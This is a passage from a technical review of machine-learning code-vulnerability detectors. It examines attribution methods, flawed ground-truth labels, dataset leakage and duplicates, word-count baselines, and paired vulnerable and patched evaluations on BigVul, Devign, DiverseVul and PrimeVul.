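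Researchers also use "faithfulness" for several measures that can disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes three tests: removing the top features, keeping only the top features, and checking whether all the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the baseline. Integrated gradients pass the last test by construction, so passing it is no evidence that they found the right lines. Cheng and colleagues found that random selections on BigVul scored well when they kept only the selected parts of the graph, but poorly when they removed those parts.

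Cheng and colleagues tested how easily unrelated code could change a verdict by masking one to three randomly chosen tokens or graph nodes at a time, 100 times per function. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of the masks that turned a "vulnerable" verdict into a "safe" one covered no part of a triggering or fixing line.

These percentages lack a baseline. Most of a function's code lies outside the labelled lines, so most random masks will miss them, whatever the detector has learned. Some of the masked code may also have been relevant. In the buffer example, lines 6 to 8 create and fill `dest`. They are neither triggering nor fixing lines, so a mask on any of them would count as unrelated to the vulnerability. But an alternative repair by Cheng and colleagues changes all three so that `dest` has only 50 bytes.

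### Retraining on flawed and repaired versions

Cheng and colleagues then retrained the detectors and kept the same attribution methods. They selected vulnerable SARD functions whose repaired versions had the same number of lines, and trained on equal numbers of both. The two versions of a function differ mainly in the lines that fix the flaw, so a feature that merely accompanies the flaw is about equally common in both classes and no longer helps the detector separate them.

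Retraining changed the accuracy of some detectors, which would have confounded the comparison. The researchers therefore continued with Reveal, IVDetect and TokenLSTM on two types of weakness where the original and retrained versions performed about equally well. The table gives the two graph-based detectors' coverage of fixing lines when seven nodes are highlighted.

| Attribution method | Reveal, original | Reveal, retrained | IVDetect, original | IVDetect, retrained |
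|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DeepLift | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On TokenLSTM, coverage rose for four of the five methods, most of all for SHAP (from 0.21 to 0.34).

Retraining changed neither GradCAM nor the ground-truth lines, so the rise in GradCAM's coverage from 0.40 to 0.68 on Reveal must come from the detector. The original Reveal presumably relied more on other code, and GradCAM's low coverage at least partly reflected that. Masking the fixing lines gave some support. It lowered IVDetect's predicted probability by 0.21 before retraining and 0.30 after, and TokenLSTM's by 0.53 before and 0.59 after. For Reveal, however, the effect fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.15.

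The attribution method matters too, since DeepLift's coverage rose on one detector and fell on the other. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which mask parts of the graph to find the ones that matter most, showed no consistent gain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods that alter the input are unsuitable for vulnerability detection. That conclusion seems too broad, because LIME and SHAP also alter the input, and both showed gains on TokenLSTM.

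On Reveal, coverage of the triggering lines mostly fell, with DeepLift's dropping from 0.75 to 0.41. This makes sense because the copying statement on line 9 of the buffer example is identical in the flawed and repaired versions, so it can't help a detector tell them apart. A detector can therefore get better at using the lines a repair changes while relying less on the line where the program fails.

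A detector can attend to the fixing lines without having learned what makes the code unsafe. Cheng and colleagues repaired 100 flagged functions from each SARD subset in new ways, for example by shrinking `dest` instead of enlarging `data`. The seven detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of these repaired functions as safe. Their accuracy on the dataset's own repairs was 55 to 87 percentage points higher, so they had probably learned what SARD's usual repairs look like.

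*VISION* (2025) reports a similar benefit from balanced training for another graph-based detector. Adding counterfactual examples, which are slightly altered functions with the opposite label, improved its predictions and attributions. In one function with an input-validation flaw, the attributions highlighted `EPERM`, a standard error code, and gave little weight to the unchecked variable and the array it indexes. An error code can be common in permission-handling code without causing the flaw, so this looks like a spurious correlation.

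The retraining experiment is good evidence that irrelevant features in the training data cause part of the mismatch in these older detectors. It does not show whether the same is true of LineVul or large language models, because Cheng and colleagues tested neither. They also avoided BigVul for the retraining because its patches contain too many unrelated changes.

### Checking highlighted lines against crashes

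Ganz's (2023) thesis, *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*, compares twelve attribution methods on the same two detectors, Devign and Reveal. It scores each method by "descriptive accuracy", the fall in a detector's performance after the highlighted code is removed. On Reveal, removing random code scored 0.18. Eleven of the methods scored lower, between 0.10 and 0.16, and only CAM did better, at 0.29.

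Either most of the methods failed to find the code that Reveal's predictions depended on, or the measure is unreliable. For instance, if several parts of the code are each enough to produce a detector's prediction, removing the most important one may not change that prediction.

*Hunting for Truth* (2023), which Ganz wrote with Rall, Härterich and Rieck and reprints in the thesis, raises another objection. If a classifier relies on water to tell pictures of boats from pictures of cars, removing the water lowers its accuracy. An attribution method that highlights the water therefore scores well, although water is not part of a boat. The method has correctly exposed a shortcut, but a security analyst who wants to find the flaw in the code needs a different test.

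The four researchers gave the ten highest-scoring lines of each flagged function as targets to a directed fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to software to steer execution towards chosen lines and trigger a crash. They replayed every crash in a debugger and recorded which highlighted lines had run and how soon the crash followed. The tests covered old, vulnerable versions of three open-source libraries that were not in the training data.

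| Source of the highlighted lines | Highlighted lines reached in crash replays | Mean distance to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| VulDeeLocator's own ranking | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| LineVul's own ranking | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| Random lines of the vulnerable function | 8.2% | 0.124 s |

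The first, second, fourth and sixth rows are averages over the same two detectors, Devign and Reveal, so the differences among them come from the attribution methods. GradCAM had one of the best descriptive accuracies on Reveal but did worst here. All the methods beat random lines, which is a demanding comparison because the random lines came from functions known to be vulnerable. LineVul did so only narrowly, at 10.0% against 8.2%.

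A line near a crash is useful to an analyst, but it may not have influenced the detector, so the test can't show which method describes the detector most accurately. Some lines also run before every crash because they come first in the function. And a fuzzer can only confirm flaws that it can trigger within the time limit, here one hour per run.

A more direct test of an attribution method is to plant something whose influence is already known. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) tests FeatureSHAP, an attribution method for language models that work on code, by inserting material that should be irrelevant, first random noise and then more realistic distractions, and checking whether it gets a low score. But material that is irrelevant to a programmer may still affect the model, so a high score could be correct. For a vulnerability detector, it would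 be safer to train the model to rely on a planted feature and then check whether the method finds it.

### Four candidates for the vulnerable line

A missing bounds check in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, shows why the ground-truth lines are also open to question. The function `xmlStrncat` appends one string to another, and a helper function counts the characters of the first string in an `int`. As in `path_name()`, a very long string makes the count wrap around to a negative value, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

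| Line | What it does | Reason to call it vulnerable | Highlighted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Increases the character count in the helper function | The number overflows here | SmoothGrad |
| 23 | Stores the count in `size` | The program accepts a negative length without checking it | GradCAM, LineVul |
| 26 | Reserves memory based on `size` | The reserved block is too small | GNNExplainer |
| 31 | Copies the second string with `memcpy` | The program writes out of bounds and crashes | LineVul |

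The developers fixed the flaw by adding two lines after line 23 that stop the function if `size` is negative. Ganz and co-authors point out that the developers could instead have changed the helper's return type to one suited to sizes, but decided against it.

If the ground truth is the set of deleted lines, this function has no labelled lines, because the patch only adds code. The wider rule that Hin and Chen use would mark line 23, which supplies the value for the new check, and could also mark later lines that run only if the check passes. A rule based on the crash would mark line 31. SmoothGrad finds the line where the number first becomes wrong, but none of these rules would count that as finding the flaw. Its score therefore depends on the choice of labelling rule, which is independent of both the detector and SmoothGrad.

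### What patches leave out and what they add

Patches that only add code are common. *VERCATION* (2024), which describes a tool for finding vulnerable versions of open-source software, examined 74 security patches. Of these, 21 (28%) only added lines, 47 added and deleted lines, and 6 only deleted lines. The patches added 941 lines in total and deleted 416, so a rule limited to deleted lines ignores most of the changes.

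Of the 1,357 changed lines, 246 (18%) had nothing to do with the vulnerability. Some were change log entries, which are easy to filter out because they aren't code, but unrelated code changes are harder to exclude. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) gives the example of a "fixing" line that merely replaces a constant with an equivalent named value. A detector that correctly ignored such a line would agree less with the ground truth. The paper also found many of BigVul's fixing commits to be large, tangled or noisy.

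Some fixes move code without rewriting it. *R+R* (2025), a study of vulnerability dataset quality, notes that a statement in the wrong place is then labelled the same way as one with the wrong content. The moved line may be harmless in itself, and the flaw may be that it runs too late.

Some functions labelled vulnerable contain no vulnerability, so no line in them can be a correct answer. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each of three datasets and found that only 39% to 65% contained a vulnerability. *Mono* (2025) adds a category of "undecidable" patches, where even experts often recognise the flaw only after seeing the fix. For these patches, the marked lines may be correct, but the function's code may not contain enough information to identify them.

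### Patches and triggers in different functions

Datasets such as BigVul record which lines developers changed but not where the vulnerability takes effect, as *SliceLocator* (2024) notes. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how often the two places are in different functions. It defines the triggering statement as the first statement along a program path to make the error appear when executed.

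The tool VulTrigger starts from the variables in the patched lines and follows their values through the program, across functions if necessary. It stops when it reaches a statement that matches one of 19 patterns, such as an array access or a division. The tool was right for 70% of 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. At least two researchers then checked each result by hand, so the final figures do not depend on the tool's accuracy.

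In 24.3% of the 769 vulnerabilities, the patch and the trigger were in different functions. The path between them involved 2.8 functions on average. In most of these cases (18.1% of the total), the patched function called the triggering function, directly or through others. In the remaining 6.2%, the trigger came after the patched function had finished.

One case is CVE-2015-8662, a video-decoding flaw. The function `ff_dwt_decode` passes a data structure to `dwt_decode53`, which reads the array element at position `ndeclevels - 1`. If `ndeclevels` is zero, the position is −1, outside the array. The patch adds a check for zero to `ff_dwt_decode` and leaves `dwt_decode53` unchanged. The usual labelling procedure would therefore label `ff_dwt_decode` vulnerable and `dwt_decode53` safe, so a detector that highlighted the faulty read in `dwt_decode53` would be counted as wrong.

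Li and colleagues also conclude that function-level detectors are much worse at finding triggering functions than at finding patched ones. They adjusted five detectors so that each found 80% of the vulnerable functions. On average, F1 was 19 percentage points lower when the triggering functions counted as vulnerable than when the patched functions did.

The drop in LineVul's F1, from 0.59 for patched functions to 0.39 for triggering functions, comes almost entirely from the smaller share of vulnerable functions in the second test. Its precision and error rates imply that about 46% of the functions were vulnerable in the first test and about 25% in the second. LineVul hardly separated the classes in either test, and it flagged about 78% of the safe functions in both. A program that flagged 80% of the functions at random would have had F1 scores of about 0.59 and 0.38.

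Triggering statements are not a perfect ground truth either. When a program fails to release memory, no single line performs the faulty action, so Li and colleagues mark the function's return statement as the trigger or, if there is none, its last line. For such flaws, the patch and the trigger are in the same function by definition, so the 24.3% partly reflects this convention.

However, bad labels probably do not fully explain the mismatch. SARD's programs come with marked flaws and mostly standard repairs, so they do not have the tangled commits that make BigVul's lines unreliable. Even on SARD, the attribution methods covered at most 23% of the fixing-line tokens for TokenLSTM, when 85% was possible.

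## A classifier that sees only word counts

Attribution scores and ground-truth lines both have faults, so comparing them cannot settle what a detector has learned. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) needed neither. They trained a classifier on word counts alone, with no access to the structure of the code, and it came close to the best published detectors on BigVul.

This matters for most of the field. Of 81 papers on machine-learning vulnerability detection published in leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024, 88% treated the task as function-level detection. BigVul and Devign were the most popular datasets, each used in 36 papers.

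### F1 without code structure

The classifier's input is a list of how often each word occurs in a function, without the order of the words. Consequently, it cannot distinguish between two invented fragments, `if (len > max) return; memcpy(buf, src, len);` and `memcpy(buf, src, len); if (len > max) return;`. The first checks the length before copying, while the second checks it only afterwards, when the damage may already have happened. Their word counts are identical, so the classifier must give them the same label.

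Risse and colleagues used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They did no pre-training, and the whole experiment took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | F1, word counts only | F1, best published detector | F1, flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
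| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The last column follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset. An F1 of 0.86 on BigVul requires both precision and recall to be at least 0.75. LineVul's published F1 of 0.91 is only 0.05 higher.

F1 is a poor measure on Devign because labelling every function vulnerable scores as high as the word-count classifier and nearly as high as the best detector. Accuracy is more informative. Labelling every function safe would be right about 54% of the time, while the word-count classifier reached 63% and the best published detector reached 68%. Word counts alone therefore gave about two thirds of the best detector's improvement over labelling everything safe.

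The experiment proves that a program can reach a high F1 on BigVul without information it would need to recognise many flaws. It doesn't prove that LineVul or any other published detector works this way, as Risse and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the result. Elsewhere in the paper, they call spurious correlations the "only plausible explanation" for the detectors' good performance, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. A transformer could reach its score without relying on such correlations. Finding out requires testing the transformer itself, for example by changing the words of a function but not its flaw.

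Not every word count is spurious. `strcpy` is a risky routine, and a function that calls it often may really be more likely to contain a flaw. The 0.86 score could therefore reflect both genuine risk and dataset artefacts, and the experiment does not identify which words separated the classes.

### What the DiverseVul score adds

The classifier scores 0.86 on BigVul but does poorly on DiverseVul, although the two datasets share their languages and labelling method. If words such as `strcpy` were a good guide to vulnerability in general, counting them should work on both. Much of the 0.86 therefore probably comes from something peculiar to BigVul.

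Risse and colleagues suggest that DiverseVul may contain fewer exploitable features, but they don't regard the result as definitive. Word counts can't reveal artefacts that depend on word order, so the 0.48 scored by CodeT5, the best published detector on DiverseVul, could come from such artefacts or from recognising the flaws.

The F1 of 0.11 may also understate how much information the word counts contain about whether a function is vulnerable. A classifier produces a probability for each function and flags the function if that probability exceeds a threshold, by default 0.5. When only 5% of functions are vulnerable, few probabilities get that high. If a classifier is right about 60% of the functions it flags but finds only 6% of the vulnerable ones, its F1 is 0.11, and a lower threshold might raise it a lot.

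Norton's thesis, *It turns out that ML-based Vulnerability Detection is not solved at all* (2026), tested seven models on twelve datasets in a common framework, VulnBench. Choosing the decision threshold on validation data instead of leaving it at 0.5 raised F1 in 96.7% of the experiments, by an average of 0.148 for models with the standard training objective. Pre-trained transformers beat graph-based networks by less than half as much, 0.070 on average. Tuning the threshold for only one of two detectors can therefore make the worse one rank higher.

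But the threshold is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two datasets, because vulnerable functions are about equally rare in BigVul, where the word-count classifier scored very well. The best published score on DiverseVul is also uncertain. In *VulnBench*, Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra (2026) got no higher than 0.31 on DiverseVul with any of their transformers, even after tuning the threshold. Their best score on Devign was 0.67, only 0.04 above the score from flagging every function.

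### Two reviewers and 300 functions

A high F1 score means that a model's predictions agree with the labels, so the score is only as reliable as the labels. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each dataset. They independently read each function's patch and, where one existed, its CVE report. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

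| Dataset | Really vulnerable | Wrong commit | Structural change | Unrelated change | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 13 | 29 | 19 | 0 |
| Devign | 47 | 27 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| DiverseVul | 65 | 1 | 23 | 11 | 0 |

"Wrong commit" means the dataset's builders mistook an ordinary commit for a security fix. This was the main problem in Devign. Zhou and colleagues began their search for fixes with keywords in commit messages, and mistakes remained even though they had security researchers check the results by hand.

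Structural changes are edits that a fix makes necessary elsewhere. Suppose the fix for a buffer overflow gives a function a new parameter for the buffer's size. Every function that calls it must then pass the size, and the usual procedure labels all of these callers vulnerable. Unrelated changes include new comments and deleted whitespace.

An earlier audit, *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, was more favourable, finding 54% of 70 BigVul labels and 80% of 70 Devign labels correct. The audit checked only functions labelled vulnerable, so Risse and colleagues are mistaken when they attribute part of the difference to its counting the labels of safe functions. Their better explanation is that the audit accepted labels in ambiguous cases, for instance when a function merely called the vulnerable one, and they did not. The three estimates of correct labels in Devign now range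 from the 24% that Pintore and colleagues cite to the audit's 80%. Much of the disagreement is probably about what to call a vulnerable function.

### Detectors that reproduce the wrong labels

Wrong labels usually make a dataset harder to learn from. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of three detectors in which label errors lowered F1 by up to 20.7%. Yet detectors score above 0.9 on BigVul, even though most of the "vulnerable" labels in the sample were wrong. Such high scores are possible only if the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

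A detector with an F1 of 0.96 must have a recall of at least 0.92, so it flags at least 92 of every 100 functions labelled vulnerable. If the reviewed sample is representative, only 39 of those 100 are really vulnerable, so at least 53 of the flagged functions do not contain the vulnerability they were labelled for. Some might contain an unreported flaw, but hardly all of them do. The detector has apparently learned something common to functions in security commits, whether or not they are vulnerable.

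The earlier audit includes a more direct test, using LineVul. The auditors retrained the model without the 70 functions they had checked, then evaluated it on them. The dataset labelled all 70 vulnerable, so every alert was correct under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, precision on BigVul fell by 50%. Since 54% of the functions were actually vulnerable, LineVul was flagging the wrongly labelled ones at least as readily as the others. The same was true on Devign, where precision fell by 29% although only 20% of the labels were wrong.

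These figures are rough, with only 70 functions per dataset, but they fit the calculation. Together, the figures and the calculation are better evidence about published detectors than the word-count experiment is. LineVul separates BigVul's two classes well, but within the class labelled vulnerable, it doesn't seem to separate real vulnerabilities from code that a security commit happened to change.

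### Flaws that depend on other code

For the 151 functions that were really vulnerable, the two reviewers also asked whether someone could recognise the vulnerability from the function alone. The answer was no for all of them.

One of them, from DiverseVul, belongs to TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices. The function splits an array into equal parts and receives the number of parts as an argument, `num_splits`. It first computes the remainder, `input_size % num_splits`, to check that the parts will be equal, then divides `input_size` by `num_splits` to get their size. If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes. The function never tests for zero, so whether the crash can happen depends on whether every caller does. According to the registry entry CVE-2021-29599, the crash can happen.

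In 64 of the 151 cases, as in this one, the vulnerability depended on an argument, and in 73 it depended on another function. For example, a Linux Wi-Fi driver copies `vs_ie->len + 2` bytes into a buffer, and whether they fit depends on what a search function elsewhere in the kernel can return. The remaining cases involved global variables and macros (9), type declarations (3) or the system on which the program runs (2).

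Here the faulty action can be visible in the function, as the division is, but the function's code isn't enough to determine whether it is a vulnerability. Li and colleagues measured a different problem, in which the patch and the faulty action are in different functions.

Risse and colleagues then tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled safe, 30 from each dataset. For 82 of them, they could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. `HTTP_Clone`, from the web cache Varnish, copies fields from one record to another. In the invented program, the caller passes a null pointer instead of the source record, and `HTTP_Clone` crashes when it tries to read the source fields.

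The 82 cases are weaker evidence than the 151. A C function can rarely verify that a pointer it receives is valid, and programmers usually leave this to the caller. By the standard of the `HTTP_Clone` example, a large part of C code would become vulnerable if a caller passed it an invalid pointer. The exercise did not cover whether such calls are likely.

### Rating risk without the callers

One objection is that a function-level detector may be able to estimate how risky a function is even if it can't decide whether the function is vulnerable. Suppose that 1,000 functions divide by an argument without testing it, and that 100 of them have a caller that can pass zero. Nobody can identify those 100 from the functions' code alone. But a detector that ranks all 1,000 above functions that do test the argument is still useful, and for the right reason.

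Static analysis tools already work this way. Researchers in that field distinguish manifest bugs, which occur whatever the caller does, from latent bugs, which occur only with particular inputs. A tool can report a latent bug together with its condition ("crashes if `num_splits` is 0") and leave the user to check the callers. Risse and colleagues accept that this can work in practice, but their complaint is about benchmarks, where there is no user to check the callers.

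The objection is right that a detector's output can still be useful when context is missing. Even if nobody can tell from the code alone whether it is vulnerable, good performance need not be spurious, because genuine risk factors would also produce scores above chance.

Honest risk ratings would not produce very high scores, however. If the detector flags all 1,000 functions in the example, its recall for this kind of flaw is 1 but its precision is 0.10, so its F1 is 0.18. An F1 of 0.96 requires at least 92% of the flagged functions to carry the vulnerable label. Honest ratings could reach that only if almost every risky-looking function also had a dangerous caller. Context dependence is therefore a strong reason to distrust the scores above 0.9 on BigVul, but a weak reason to distrust the modest scores on DiverseVul.

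The figure of 151 out of 151 also depends on the reviewers' strict definition, which counts a vulnerability as context-dependent if identifying it requires any code outside the function, including the behaviour of a library call. Nong and colleagues report a much lower figure from *Mono*, which used its own criterion and found about one CVE in six undecidable from the code supplied. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* presents a benchmark covering 25 dangerous types of weakness. Its builders filtered functions from seven public datasets and added synthesised ones. Seven researchers then checked the candidates and found that 92% were genuine vulnerabilities, correctly labelled and self-contained within one function. Self-contained vulnerable functions therefore exist, but because the builders had filtered the data first, the 92% doesn't measure how common such functions are in the original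 datasets.

Risse and colleagues consider several remedies. A detector could abstain when the function alone isn't enough to decide, but by their count it would abstain almost always. It could receive the whole repository as context, which is possible with all three datasets because they record the commits. Or it could produce the condition under which the function is vulnerable, ideally as a test that triggers the flaw in the real program. They warn that adding the repository alone would not fix the benchmark, since a model that didn't use it could still score well. These limits don't apply to a tool that searches a whole project, because it can read the function's callers.

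### How artefacts enter a dataset

Artefacts were a problem before BigVul existed. Arp, Quiring and colleagues re-examined VulDeePecker, an early neural detector, in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), an updated version of a 2022 paper. They trained it on 39,757 snippets of code that handle buffers, 26% of them labelled vulnerable, and used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the ten most important tokens in each snippet. Brackets and commas were among the most important tokens throughout, although they are common in both vulnerable and non-vulnerable code.

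Relevance scores can mislead, but Arp and colleagues had a second piece of evidence. They trained a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, on runs of up to three tokens, ignoring each run's position in the snippet. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it found 96% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 82% for VulDeePecker, and it had about one eighteenth as many parameters. Good performance on this dataset therefore did not require reading the whole snippet in order.

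Data preparation caused some of the problem. VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaces numbers with generic tokens, so a 10-byte buffer and a 100-byte buffer can look the same. For many overflows, the buffer's size determines whether the code is safe. When preprocessing removes that size, the snippet keeps its label, so a model that still predicts the label correctly must be using other information.

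Function names in synthetic test programs can reveal which code is vulnerable. Norton and colleagues point out that Juliet, a collection of generated C and C++ examples, contains functions with names like `CWE114_bad()`. Their framework can replace such names before training. The best F1 scores in their tests were 0.90 on Juliet and 0.96 on the VulDeePecker data, far above the 0.31 on DiverseVul. They attribute the difference to artificially inflated scores on synthetic data. That is probably part of the reason, but synthetic programs also have cleaner labels and simpler flaws, which would legitimately raise F1.

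The choice of safe functions may also create artefacts in datasets built from patches. BigVul's safe functions come from the same files as the vulnerable ones, but the security commit did not change them. The two classes therefore differ in whether a developer edited the function as well as in whether it is vulnerable, and edited functions may be longer or do different work. Devign avoids this difference by taking both classes from edited functions, which may be why word counts helped less there. But the difference can't fully explain the BigVul result, because DiverseVul also takes its safe functions from code that the commits left unchanged, and word counts achieved little on it.

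The safe labels also contain errors. The 2023 audit found a few BigVul functions that appear twice, word for word, once as safe and once as vulnerable. Nobody knew about the flaw at the time of the first commit, and a later report revealed it. Such pairs expose only the flaws that somebody eventually found. In another dataset, the same research group had counted at least twice as many undiscovered vulnerabilities as known ones. Some of a detector's apparent false positives may therefore be real vulnerabilities.

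### Duplicates and leakage

Software projects contain several versions of the same function, families of similar functions, and code copied under new names. If experimenters split the data at random, one copy can end up in the training set and another in the test set. This overlap, called leakage, lets the model reproduce a memorized label instead of inferring it from the code.

The audit counted near-copies with the same label and then measured LineVul's score with and without the copies of test functions. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the labels. D2A is a dataset labelled by a static analyser.

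| Dataset | Functions without a near-copy | MCC with duplicates | MCC without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Devign | 90% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Juliet | 16% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| D2A | 2% | 0.77 | 0.14 |

Almost all of LineVul's apparent skill on D2A came from memorising duplicated functions. Without the duplicates, its recall fell from 0.63 to 0.05. Each distinct function had 57 duplicates on average, because the dataset repeats a function for each line the analyser flagged and two of its six projects derive from the same code.

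LineVul's high F1 on BigVul did not change, so duplicates do not explain it. They are also unlikely to explain the score of 0.86 from word counts. The labelling pattern is the better candidate.

Leakage had a much larger effect in a related task, repairing vulnerable functions. *R+R* examined a repair dataset that merges BigVul with CVEfixes, a similar collection. The two overlap, and after repeats within the test set were removed, 796 of the remaining 1,615 test samples were also in the training set. VulRepair, a repair model based on CodeT5, produced the exact reference fix for 40% of the original test samples. That rate fell to 13% when the shared samples were removed from the test set, and to 9% when they were removed from the training set instead. The original 40% implies that VulRepair fixed roughly two thirds of the test samples that were also in its training set.

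These numbers don't carry over to detection. A repair model has to reproduce a particular piece of text, which is hard to do by chance but easy if the model has memorized it, whereas a detector only has to choose between two labels. The study also checked the labels of 68 of the remaining samples and found 30 accurate, but a label had to give the right type of weakness to count as accurate. Some of these errors would not affect a detector that only predicts whether code is vulnerable.

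Removing duplicates takes little effort, and PrimeVul's builders did it, but many other dataset builders don't discuss the problem. Nong and colleagues collected 1,522 papers on vulnerability data and analysed 111 of them in depth. Leakage was a relevant concern for 90 of the datasets in these papers, and it went unaddressed in 49 of them. Readers can't tell whether those 49 datasets have leakage.

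The survey also shows why context is often missing. Of 41 datasets of code samples, 20 took their vulnerabilities from real projects, but only 3 kept the code in its deployed form, such as a whole module, and only 2 did both. Extracting single functions makes automatic labelling practical, but it also removes their callers.

Datasets of working exploits and tests avoid much of this, because running the exploit confirms the flaw. Of 24 such datasets, 23 had independently checked labels. But they take a lot of work to build. For one benchmark, a review of 448 CVEs produced 23 usable cases, while BigVul has 10,900 vulnerable functions.

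## Telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions

LineVul did not seem to distinguish real vulnerabilities from other code that a security commit had changed, but the evidence was only 70 hand-checked functions per dataset. Pairing vulnerable functions with their patched versions allows a similar test on thousands of functions.

The vulnerable and patched versions of a function do the same job in the same style and share nearly all their words, so most dataset artefacts are present in both. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) show a pair from GPAC, a multimedia program. The vulnerable version doesn't check whether an array index, `pps_id`, is negative. The fix extends the existing check to `(pps_id<0) || (pps_id > 255)`, which would barely change the function's word counts.

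A detector that relies only on features the patch doesn't change must classify both versions the same way. The invented detector with an F1 of 0.90, for example, flags every function that calls a certain routine. If the fixes keep those calls, it flags 45 of the 50 vulnerable functions and 45 of their 50 patched versions. It classifies no pair correctly, and its F1 on these 100 functions is 0.64.

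### PrimeVul's pairs and their four outcomes

Risse and Böhme published a set of vulnerable functions paired with their patched versions before Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, which has stricter labels and is split by date. To find duplicates, Ding and colleagues removed spaces and line breaks from every function before comparing them, so a reformatted copy still counted as a copy. In BigVul's usual split, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data, while PrimeVul has none. Ding and colleagues also kept all functions from one commit in the same part of the split, because developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once.

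Three reviewers checked samples of 50 functions from PrimeVul and found 86% of the labels correct under one of its two labelling rules and 92% under the other. The same process found 24% of Devign's labels correct, which is the figure Pintore and colleagues cite.

The dataset contains 5,480 pairs, 564 of them in the test set. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. A detector classifies each version separately, so each pair has one of four outcomes. The last column of the table shows how often each outcome would occur if the detector flagged every function with the same probability p, regardless of its code. This baseline comes from *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026).

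| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Share if the code is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | cleared | p(1 − p) |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | p² |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | (1 − p)² |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | p(1 − p) |

A coin toss gets 25% of pairs right, but it also reverses 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed share from the correct share and call the result the net score. It is zero for any detector that ignores the code, however often it flags. Recall is the correct share plus the both-flagged share, and the false-positive rate is the reversed share plus the both-flagged share, so

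net score = correct − reversed = recall − false-positive rate

### StarCoder2's fall from 0.68 to 0.03

The best-known PrimeVul result concerns StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Pairs correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.683 | 35.2% | 42.0% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
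| BigVul | PrimeVul | 0.031 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 97.7% | 0.5% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 0.181 | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |

The BigVul model's F1 of 0.031 on PrimeVul's test set is lower than the 0.05 it would have scored by flagging every function. It flagged almost nothing, so it missed almost all the vulnerabilities.

StarCoder2's F1 is lower on PrimeVul partly because vulnerable functions are rarer there, which lowers F1 even if the model's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Its accuracy and F1 on BigVul imply a recall of about 73% and a false-positive rate of about 2.4%, if 5.6% of the test functions were vulnerable, as in the usual split. With those rates, its F1 on PrimeVul would have been about 0.56. The rest of the fall must have other causes, such as cleaner labels, fewer duplicates or newer code, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

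Training StarCoder2 on PrimeVul raised its F1 only to 0.181, below the 0.209 of the much smaller CodeBERT. StarCoder2 labeled both functions correctly in 13 of the 564 pairs and swapped the labels in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Its 35% on BigVul's own pairs is much better. It may have recognised some real fixes, or it may have learned what patched code tends to look like, such as having more checks. A good pair score therefore doesn't prove that a detector is identifying the flaw itself.

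Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning. When asked to reason step by step, it got 12.9% of the pairs right, compared with 22.7% for random guessing, and they concluded that it could not even outperform guessing. But random guessing also reversed 24.7% of the pairs, while GPT-4 reversed only 8.3%. GPT-4 got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, a net score of 4.6 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce that difference, so GPT-4 could tell some versions apart, although not many.

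Different training methods helped little. Contrastive learning, for example, pushes functions with different labels apart in the model's internal representation. It raised the share of correct pairs from 1.6% to 2.3% for UniXcoder, a model of CodeBERT's size. *PatchCon* (2026) also uses contrastive learning, but gives vulnerable–patched pairs extra weight during training. It also points out that the usual metrics don't measure whether a detector scores a vulnerable function higher than its fixed version.

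### Fine-tuned language models and the "Semantic Trap"

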